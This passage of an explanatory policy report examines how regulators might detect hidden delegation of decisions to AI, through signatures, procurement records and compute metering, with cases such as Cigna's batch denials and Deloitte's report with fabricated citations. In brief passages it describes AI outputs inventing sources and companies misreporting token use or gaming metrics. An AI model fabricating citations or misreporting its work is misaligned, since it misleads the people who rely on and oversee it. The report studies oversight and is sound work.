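A signer who hasn't studied a case still has some power. Aghion and Tirole observe in a footnote that an uninformed boss can sometimes withhold approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the worst options. A claims reviewer could refuse to sign until the AI showed her the page of the medical record that supported its answer. This works only when she can check the evidence with little effort.

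Other research also suggests that people may try less as AI improves. Dell'Acqua modeled this effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters with a better AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with a worse one. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that more reliable AI can make its human overseers harder and more expensive to motivate, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

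The claims example shows why motivating a reviewer becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose the contractor pays its reviewer only for the errors she finds. Each claim takes $20 of her time, and the AI is wrong in 3% of them, so she needs about $667 per error even if she catches every one. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.3%, she needs about $6,667. An error costs the claimant only $400, so an employer that cared only about preventing errors would not pay for the review in either case. The main reason to require the review is then the public's interest in having a human make the decision.

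### Cigna's batch denials

The best-documented American case involved software much simpler than modern AI. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. The software checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who rejected it in a batch with an electronic signature.

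According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

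PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had often paid for them without question. PxDx kept the doctor's signature but removed the expense of a real review, which had protected patients with small claims.

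Cigna adopted a 2014 proposal to add a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had needed a review costing a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by refusing the claims.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so few were likely to uncover a mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it even though it confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his file and found that the test had been medically necessary.

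Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team that developed PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. But he told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

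Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd ruled partly for each side on 31 March 2025. Cigna had submitted a statement from one of its medical officers that PxDx was not used on the claims of three plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, because a signed denial letter looks the same whether or not PxDx was used, and Drozd accepted that they could not sue over its use.

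Drozd let other plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under their benefit plans. The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors controlled PxDx. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He considered only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. He gave the plaintiffs 21 days to revise their complaint.

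Cigna maintains that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm. This matters little to a patient who was promised a doctor's judgement, because a doctor's signature can hide reliance on a simple list as easily as on a language model.

### Robo-signed foreclosures

People may sign documents without checking them even when no software makes the judgement. In many American states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home must give a court a sworn statement from someone who knows the facts of the loan. In 2010, lawyers for homeowners questioned the people who signed these statements and learned that some had not read them. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a normal working month. The practice became known as robo-signing.

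DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, had employees sign the names of other people who were authorised to sign. It produced more than a million such documents, and its founder was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

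Banks argued that most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. As with the accurate decisions in the claims example, people could not tell from a correct foreclosure that nobody had examined the file. But the signers had sworn that they knew the facts personally, and lawyers could disprove this by asking how they spent their working day. A reviewer who signs a claim without stating what she read gives lawyers no such statement to disprove.

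In the robo-signing scandal, even a legal duty to tell the truth under oath failed to stop people from signing blindly while volumes were high and nobody asked questions. Most robo-signers were not licensed professionals, so the scandal doesn't show how well a licence deters the practice.

### Experiments on automation bias

Cigna's doctors and the robo-signers reportedly didn't look at the files. A reviewer who does look may still show automation bias, which researchers can measure by giving people wrong advice.

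Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms after seeing suggestions said to come from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

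Advice from humans can also cause this problem. The same paper describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. A signer who reviews a junior colleague's work may be similarly vulnerable.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help reviewers think for themselves. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries to a global health competition. One group worked without AI, a second saw an AI's pass-or-fail recommendations, and a third saw both the recommendations and the AI's reasons. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community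 screeners.

Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting entries. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than evaluators who worked alone. Those who saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendations more often but made no better decisions than those who saw only the recommendations. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found similar effects among experts and non-experts, which is discouraging for a policy that relies on expertise. Still, evaluators with AI made better choices than those without it, whether or not they saw its reasons.

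Later studies of explanations have had mixed results. Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found evidence that narrative explanations made people rely more on an AI's prediction both when it was right and when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports better results on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors, still less than half, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. Explanations may have helped because readers can check the logic of an LSAT answer against the question.

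AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they cannot decide. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions designed so that the AI would be wrong. According to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones restored some caution, but people still said "I don't know" far less often than they did without AI. A reviewer faces the same temptation to decide on an incomplete file when they should send it back for more documents.

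Other experiments found much less deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that automation bias occurred about 7% of the time and that participants were reluctant to accept any AI suggestion that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Fewer than 10% of either group followed incorrect advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

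Part of the gap may be because the pathologists formed a view before seeing the AI's suggestion and then chose whether to change it, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they read the scan. The tasks and participants differed in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. It does fit the Aghion and Tirole model, in which a signer who waits for the recommendation studies less.

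Working conditions also seem to matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. An employer that requires a paragraph of justification for every override, and nothing for an approval, also makes correcting the AI harder than agreeing with it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with AI recommendations that sometimes favoured a particular racial group. Participants chose candidates from different groups at similar rates without a biased AI, but favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time when it was biased.

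Most experiments are also short, while a claims reviewer does the same work every day. Spatola (2026) reports from his own research, in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, that people relied increasingly on tools that gave direct answers and then missed even obvious errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue," in which people who supervise multi-step AI agents stop paying close attention after approving one request after another. The short experiments may therefore understate how much a full-time signer defers to the AI, although a professional who expects an audit might be more careful than a paid volunteer.

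A reviewer who resists the AI will not necessarily improve the decisions. *Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was more accurate than the human, adding the human tended to reduce accuracy. A programme that requires sign-off for the sake of human authority may have to accept some extra errors.

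### Finding someone who will sign

One reviewer who signs 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. Reviewing every claim properly would take 32 people. At the hourly rate in the claims example, the single reviewer costs $640 a day, so the contractor still saves $18,860 a day compared with proper review.

An inspector who counted signatures per licence would notice 1,000 in a day. The contractor could spread them over 32 licence holders, each of whom would sign about 31 claims in a quarter of an hour. The total pay would be the same, but the contractor would need to find 32 willing people, any of whom might report it.

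A contractor can easily find one licensed reviewer who will sign claims without reading them. If only 2% of reviewers would do this, a contractor that approached 50 at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and with 200 the chance would be 98%. The honesty of the average professional does little to protect claimants if the contractor can choose the signer and one signer can approve everything. Careful reviewers would lose the work to that signer without being dismissed.

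The contractor can also use its payment terms to select for fast reviewers. If it pays $2 per signature, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each claim earns $8 an hour, and one who spends 29 seconds earns about $250. Careful reviewers will turn the contract down, and those who remain may truthfully say that nobody told them to skip the reading.

Some licence holders lend their names to work they have not seen. Engineers call this "plan stamping", and it breaches the rule on responsible charge. Electronic signatures make it easier, since an employee with the signer's password, or a script, can sign a whole batch of files in her name. Each file then contains a genuine licence number, even though its holder may have been away when the files were signed.

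Doctors have allegedly sold signatures on a large scale. In April 2019, US prosecutors charged 24 people over an alleged $1.2 billion scheme to bill Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, for unnecessary back, wrist and knee braces. According to the prosecutors, telemedicine companies paid doctors to prescribe braces for patients they had never met, after a short phone call or no contact. The doctors had passed the same exams as their colleagues and could also lose their licences.

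### A named person who can refuse

The best argument for sign-off is that it gives an identifiable person the power to stop a decision. Without a required signature, an automated process continues until somebody outside it intervenes. If the law requires a signature, a reviewer who finds a problem can refuse to sign, and the contractor cannot lawfully proceed until it answers her objection or finds someone else to sign.

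Sign-off can be useful even if the reviewer reads only some of the files. Suppose she properly reads 20 of the day's 1,000 claims, which takes five hours, and a software update raises the AI's error rate from 3% to 30%. If she recognises the errors in them, she should find about six and has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding none. She could then refuse to sign the other 980. This would not give every claimant a human decision, but it would protect them from a sudden breakdown that might otherwise continue until enough people complained.

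Signers can also become witnesses. Former Cigna doctors told reporters how they cleared claims. The company's records listed denials by doctor, so the reporters could work out that some doctors could not have read the files. In the foreclosure cases, lawyers knew whom to question because each statement had a signer's name on it.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles a person can have in an automated process, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing the process down. They argue that regulators should decide which role they want the person to have, and warn against adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. A signer with 29 seconds per claim cannot correct many errors, but she can still be responsible for them. If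 she had no realistic chance to find them, she becomes the kind of scapegoat Elish described.

Lawmakers can make the signature more informative by specifying what the signer must state. If a reviewer certifies that she read the medical record and could have refused the AI's recommendation, a licensing board can investigate those claims. A dishonest reviewer could still sign, as the robo-signers did, but she would be making a false statement as well as doing poor work. False statements are easier to punish than poor work alone, and having to make one may deter people who would otherwise have clicked "approve" without much thought.

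A signer's power to refuse also depends on the consequences she faces for refusing. A Cigna doctor who opened every file would have cleared far fewer cases on the monthly scorecard. According to Khan, an early version of California's SB 1011, a 2026 bill on critical infrastructure, would have banned system designs and performance metrics that might push workers to accept an AI's recommendations. The later version Khan describes gives workers "unimpeded authority" to override the AI but no longer contains that ban, so an employer could still measure how quickly workers approve the AI's answers.

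## Procurement records

Invoices are harder to fake than signatures on a file, because the supplier keeps a copy and someone has to pay them. Governments also publish notices of many purchases, with the supplier's name and the price. An auditor who finds a bill for AI software can disprove an agency's statement that it uses none, without asking anyone how they make decisions. Determining whether the agency delegated decisions to that software takes several more steps, and procurement records support only the first few.

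### From an invoice to a decision

Suppose the public insurance programme obtains all of the claims contractor's purchasing papers.

| Record | What the auditor learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | The contractor wanted software to recommend claim decisions | Whether it uses the software that way |
| Contract with the AI supplier | Price of $0.50 per claim, terms on data and logs | Whether reviewers see the recommendation before forming a view |
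| Invoices | The system processed 1,000 claims a day | Whether anyone read the files |
| Licence count | 32 reviewers have accounts | Who logs in, and how far they defer to the AI |

A contractor signs the same contract and pays the same $500 a day whether its reviewers study every claim for 15 minutes before consulting the AI as a second opinion or approve everything unread. Among contractors that have bought the system, the contract therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the signature.

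Whether a contractor bought AI at all is slightly more informative, but less so as AI spreads. If every rubber-stamping contractor buys AI and only half of the honest ones do, a purchase doubles the odds that a contractor is rubber-stamping. Once 95% of honest contractors have bought it too, a purchase raises those odds by only about 5%.

A contractor's spending on staff is better evidence of hidden delegation than its spending on software. Deciding 1,000 claims a day properly takes 250 hours of reviewers' time, so a payroll with only one reviewer is close to proof that nobody studies most of the claims. The price in the winning tender can be equally strong evidence. A proper review costs $20, so a contractor that offers to decide claims for $5 each almost certainly doesn't plan to review them properly.

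A contractor that rubber-stamps the AI's output spends only about $1.14 per claim ($0.50 for the AI and $0.64 for 29 seconds of a reviewer's time). It can charge $21 and keep the difference, so a high price does not prove careful review. It can also underbid any careful rival, so a programme that awards the work to the lowest bidder is in effect choosing delegation, even if its contract requires licensed reviewers.

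### What agencies report about themselves

Many governments ask their agencies to list the AI they use, and auditors can check those lists against purchases. New York City's list includes how agencies procured each tool, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026), though critics call the list imperfect. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools reported by 19 agencies for 2025, up from 55 a year earlier. Another 39 agencies took part but reported none, including the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on hiring software.

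An agency must report a tool only if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. Each agency decides for itself whether its tools meet these criteria. In August 2026, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how the city governs its own AI, separate from his audit of the hiring law. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report them. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due by June, is supposed to analyse those tools and take complaints from the public. In July, City Hall said the budget included six positions for it.

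For 2025, the city also asked agencies how autonomous each tool was, which comes closer to measuring delegation than a purchasing record does. Employees can use or ignore the output of an "informative" tool. A "supervised" tool acts only with an employee's permission, a "monitored" one acts unless an employee overrides it, and a "fully autonomous" one acts alone. These levels describe what employees are allowed to do, so a tool counts as informative even if a case manager follows every score. The claims contractor's system would count as supervised even if no one read the claims. In one of the city's examples of a monitored tool, a manager can replace the tool's score but must document the reason, which discourages overrides.

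One entry suggests that these labels can fit loosely. The city's child welfare agency can give an extra quality review to about 3,000 of its 50,000 annual investigations, and it selects those that a predictive model ranks as most likely to involve severe future harm. The reviewers never see the scores. The agency classes the model as informative, which may be right if managers often depart from the ranking, but the entry describes no such departures. The agency developed the model itself and lists no vendor, so a search of purchasing records would probably have missed it.

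US federal agencies publish AI inventories too. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 2024, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings, a think tank, puts the increase at 69%, evidently because it uses a different total for 2024. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected new uses, better reporting and NASA, whose list had grown by roughly 2,260% to 425 entries.

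Auditors keep finding gaps in these inventories. The US Department of Agriculture listed 82 AI uses in operation, but inspectors could not verify that the list was complete because it relied entirely on an annual request for self-reports, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The department had put 73 of the 82 into operation without the required security authorisation. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, and that officials could not determine why they had published none before. That September, the agency's inspector general was still asking it to classify high-impact uses better (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The Justice Department acknowledges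 that its inventory is incomplete because legal restrictions keep some information out, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

AI uses labeled "high-impact" require extra safeguards. The label depends partly on whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, so agencies have to judge how much they rely on a system, much as employers do under New York City's hiring law. The Agriculture Department's inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact and found that the department had not carried out or documented the required assessments.

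An inventory can also be complete and still reveal little. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory contained the required information. But the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

### Contracts that never mention AI

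In a March 2026 audit, the Government Accountability Office found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had left several AI systems out of its inventory, including some that contractors supplied. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities partly with biometric technology, used AI. The agency's criminal investigators had also left out several contracted tools for gathering online information. They said that earlier federal instructions were unclear about commercial products, and they planned to submit seven more entries.

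GAO recommended that the IRS identify all its existing contracts involving AI. A procurement official told the auditors that the agency had not yet examined thousands of contracting documents. The IRS already had contract-management software with an AI-enabled text search, which it had listed in its AI inventory, but as of May 2025 it had no plans to use the software to search for AI.

Its procurement officials warned that keyword searches could miss systems because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology used to produce it. An official who had tested such searches still thought they were feasible. Buying results is often sensible, and federal guidance encourages it, but it leaves AI out of the procurement records. If the claims programme's contract specifies only 1,000 accurate decisions a day, searching it will not reveal how the contractor makes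 them.

### Duties in the contract

A buyer can also use the contract to create the evidence it will later need. In the US, the main federal instructions on buying and using AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its memorandum M-25-21, on using AI, requires safeguards for high-impact systems, including testing, training, human oversight and a way to appeal. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that M-25-22, on buying AI, requires contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. OMB has also told agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI when appropriate. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, also requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

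Most of these purchasing terms protect the government as a customer. They leave each agency to specify how much time a reviewer must have for each case, or what the vendor must log about the reviewer's decision. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, address delegation somewhat more directly. The full version, intended for high-risk systems, requires suppliers to provide automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Buyers choose whether to use the clauses.

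The claims programme could require its contractor to do four things:

- log each recommendation, each decision, and whether the reviewer opened the file before she saw the recommendation;
- pay for at least 250 hours of review per 1,000 claims;
- name every AI system it uses and give notice before switching on a new one;
- let auditors inspect its payroll and interview its reviewers.

The contractor accepts these terms when it signs, so the programme can inspect the records without a court order. The programme can also withhold payment for a missing log without showing that any claimant lost money. The staffing duty is probably the most useful of the four because it removes most of the contractor's incentive to delegate. A contractor that has to pay for 250 hours anyway saves nothing by leaving the files unread, unless it can give the reviewers other work during those hours. The reviewers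 may still prefer to approve files without reading them.

Agencies in a hurry may be unable to negotiate such terms. GAO describes a team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency that used an existing contract to get AI for hazard planning because awarding a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms the team could add, and the team could not require the vendor to keep testing the system after the award.

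### AI that bypasses the purchasing office

Organisations can acquire AI without deciding to buy it. GAO found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, had bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a customer service chatbot it had not requested. That chatbot at least came with a purchase that could be examined, but when a supplier adds AI to a product in a routine update, the customer may have only an old contract for a word processor or a records system. The 2022 law behind the federal inventories excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. This spares agencies from reporting every spellchecker, but it may also exclude a word processor's assistant that an official asks for advice on whether to grant an application.

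Price is also a poor guide to how widely an agency uses an AI system. In August 2025 GSA reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for government-wide use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic offered each agency a year's access for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. An auditor who ranked an agency's purchases by cost would find its most widely used AI system near the bottom of the list.

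Small purchases may not appear in public data because federal agencies generally don't have to report purchases under $15,000 to the government's contract database. At $20 a month, an office could buy 62 one-year chatbot subscriptions and stay below that threshold. Some very large purchases are also harder to trace. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, using an authority generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. GAO had previously found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

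When staff use AI through personal accounts, the employer receives no invoice. The Agriculture Department's inspectors call unsanctioned use "shadow AI" and warn that relying on self-reports can contribute to it. In response, the department promised an AI checklist for every IT purchase, with its chief AI officer or a delegate approving or denying each submission. This should catch systems that pass through the purchasing office. It may also lead some employees to bypass that office, since someone who would wait weeks for approval can open a free chatbot on their phone.

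### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A buyer that keeps good records of its own software can still miss AI that its contractors use. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review independently whether the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. CFO Dive reported that a notice on AusTender, the government's public procurement site, valued the contract at about A$440,000.

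Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist told Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that an academic had found serious errors in it, according to correspondence the department later released. The report cited two books whose supposed author said they did not exist, and it cited an article in support of a design principle when the article argued for something else. Paoli (2025) reported that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

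Deloitte staff apologised and attributed the errors to poorly transcribed references. On 2 September, however, Deloitte wrote to a different department, Finance, that generative AI had probably contributed. The employment department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11.

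Deloitte issued a corrected report on 26 September and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Deloitte describes AI as a drafting tool, which would not amount to delegation. But Christopher Rudge, the academic who found the errors, suggested that the original claims had lacked solid evidence, according to SightsIn Plus. Neither the contract notice nor the invoices could settle that disagreement. The errors came to light because Rudge, a specialist, noticed that the report named books a colleague had never written.

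The corrected report discloses the agreed AI use, including that the department licensed and hosted the tools for the code analysis. The department therefore already had records of AI in the project, but only of the use it had approved. According to SightsIn Plus, the department indicated that future consultancy contracts may include stricter guidelines on AI, which falls well short of an enforceable duty. A clause requiring consultants to list every task they give to AI would have made Deloitte's omission a clear breach. But it would still have relied on Deloitte's staff to complete the list, and they had already failed to follow a similar rule of Deloitte's own.

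The refund was about 22% of the contract's value. A penalty of that size would not deter the claims contractor. If it charges $21 per claim, it earns $5.25 million over 250 working days, and rubber-stamping saves it about $4.7 million of that. Repaying 22% of the fee would cost less than $1.2 million, so rubber-stamping would still save it money even if the programme caught it every year. Deloitte also had a reputation to protect, which probably mattered more to it than the money. But in November 2025 Paoli reported similar problems in a Deloitte report for a Canadian government.

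### Private buyers

Rishniw's letters are public because a government department was the client and had to answer a freedom of information request. Private firms publish no equivalent tenders, contract notices or AI inventories, and their accounts rarely separate an AI subscription from other software. A patient therefore cannot look up whether her insurer bought a system for refusing claims. A regulator with inspection powers, such as the Texas insurance commissioner, can demand the contracts, and so can a court once someone has sued.

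Public programmes that outsource their decisions have a similar blind spot. The insurance programme's contract with the claims contractor is a government record, but the contractor's $0.50-per-claim deal with its AI supplier is between two private companies. Unless the programme's own contract gives it the right to see that deal, it may have no more access to it than the claimants do.

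## Metering computing power

A contractor can keep its deal with an AI supplier private, but the supplier still needs chips to produce every recommendation. Chips are expensive, and their owners keep careful records of their use so that they can charge for it. A regulator with access to those records could measure how much computing work, or compute, an organisation uses without asking what it bought or who signed for it.

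### Why regulators count compute

Unlike a trained AI model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy, an advanced AI chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars and needs a lot of electricity. Very few companies supply these chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's providing much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from a dozen or so chip designers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computers over the internet).

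Lawmakers can also write compute thresholds into statutes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual additions or multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

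Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, above both thresholds.

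Both thresholds identify powerful models, but they don't measure how much anyone uses a model after training. To track use, a regulator would have to meter inference, the work of running a trained model, which takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter per token. Suppose the claims contractor's AI has 100 billion active parameters and processes 20,000 tokens per claim, counting the file it reads and the recommendation it writes. Deciding 1,000 claims a day then takes 20 million tokens, or 4 × 10^18 operations. At 250 working days a year, the contractor would need 10,000 years to use 10^25 operations.

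Its use of chip-hours is just as small. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with a large open model, when each request has eight input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, a day of claims would occupy the rack for less than six seconds, or one chip for about seven minutes. Long files would take more time, but an organisation can delegate thousands of decisions to AI without using enough compute to stand out.

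### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider has to know who to bill and for how much, so it already holds some of the data a metering rule would require.

| | What the provider can record | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account holder and whoever pays | Which of a reseller's clients sent the work |
| Chip-hours | How many chips the customer used and for how long | What the work was for |
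| Tokens | The number read and written, if the provider also runs the model | Whether anyone relied on them |
| Workload type | Training or inference, from the pattern of chip use | Whether the model drafted a letter or decided a claim |

A customer that rents chips and installs its own model pays for time, so the provider may have no token count. When the provider runs the model, it could also read the prompts and outputs. Contracts and privacy law usually limit this, which protects the medical records in the contractor's files. Even a full transcript would not show whether the reviewer had read the claim in another window.

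*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments. The largest providers already collect data on how much compute a customer uses and whether it goes to training or inference. Under the proposal, they would also have to log tokens, so that tax authorities could compare the logs with what AI companies report.

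AI companies have the means and the motive to misreport computing use. They can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or generate reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A company that charges by the token gains by overstating the count to customers and, if tokens are taxed, by understating it to the government.

The proposal deals with this in three stages. The cloud provider first tries to verify the count from outside the model. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so a tax introduced now would need the third, which is hard to write into law because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

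### Twenty million tokens a day

As long as the AI runs once per claim, the contractor uses the same 20 million tokens a day and pays the same AI bill whether its reviewers study every claim or approve the recommendations unread. The token count therefore can't be used to tell which they are doing.

Careful review can use more tokens than rubber-stamping. A reviewer who doubts a recommendation might ask the AI which page of the medical record supports it, have the AI argue the opposite case, and give it a document that was missing from the file. If this brings the total to 50,000 tokens per claim, an employer that handles 1,000 claims a day uses 50 million tokens daily. An inspector who treated heavy use as a sign of delegation would investigate that employer and leave the rubber-stamping contractor alone.

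Treating heavy use as a sign of care would not work for long either. A contractor could have a script ask the AI follow-up questions and discard the answers, which, like the idle files in the earlier example, would raise the measure without improving any decision. The AI costs $0.50 for 20,000 tokens, so 30,000 extra tokens would add $0.75 per claim, and the contractor would still save $18.75 on each one.

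A meter, like an invoice, is better at disproving than confirming a contractor's statement that its reviewers work unaided. Unlike a flat-rate subscription invoice, it would also show when AI use began. If token use jumped in the month the contractor let most of its reviewers go, the programme would have a good reason to send an inspector.

### Reporting and caps

The mildest rule would require organisations or their cloud providers to report computing use above a threshold. Setting the threshold is difficult because important decisions can take so few tokens. A threshold of 10 million tokens a day would apply to the contractor, but also to many programmers. Epoch AI cites 60 trillion tokens for Meta's 85,000 employees in one month, an average of about 23.5 million per person per day, which is more than the contractor needs for 1,000 claims.

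Reporting by function would be more useful. The public insurance programme could require every contractor to report its tokens per claim for each function, and then compare contractors that do the same work. But only the contractor knows how to assign its tokens to functions, so one that wanted to hide how it used the AI could record the tokens used for recommendations under "correspondence".

A second option is to cap the tokens an organisation may use for each function. A cap depends on the same labels, and it constrains careful reviewers first. With a cap of 20,000 tokens per claim, the rubber-stamping contractor could continue as before, while a reviewer who wanted to question the AI would run out of tokens. With a cap of 5,000, the contractor could send the AI a shortened file and approve whatever came back, probably with more errors. A cap of zero would forbid delegation to AI, but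 that would amount to reserving the task for humans, as Texas does with refusals of treatment.

### Taxes on tokens and compute

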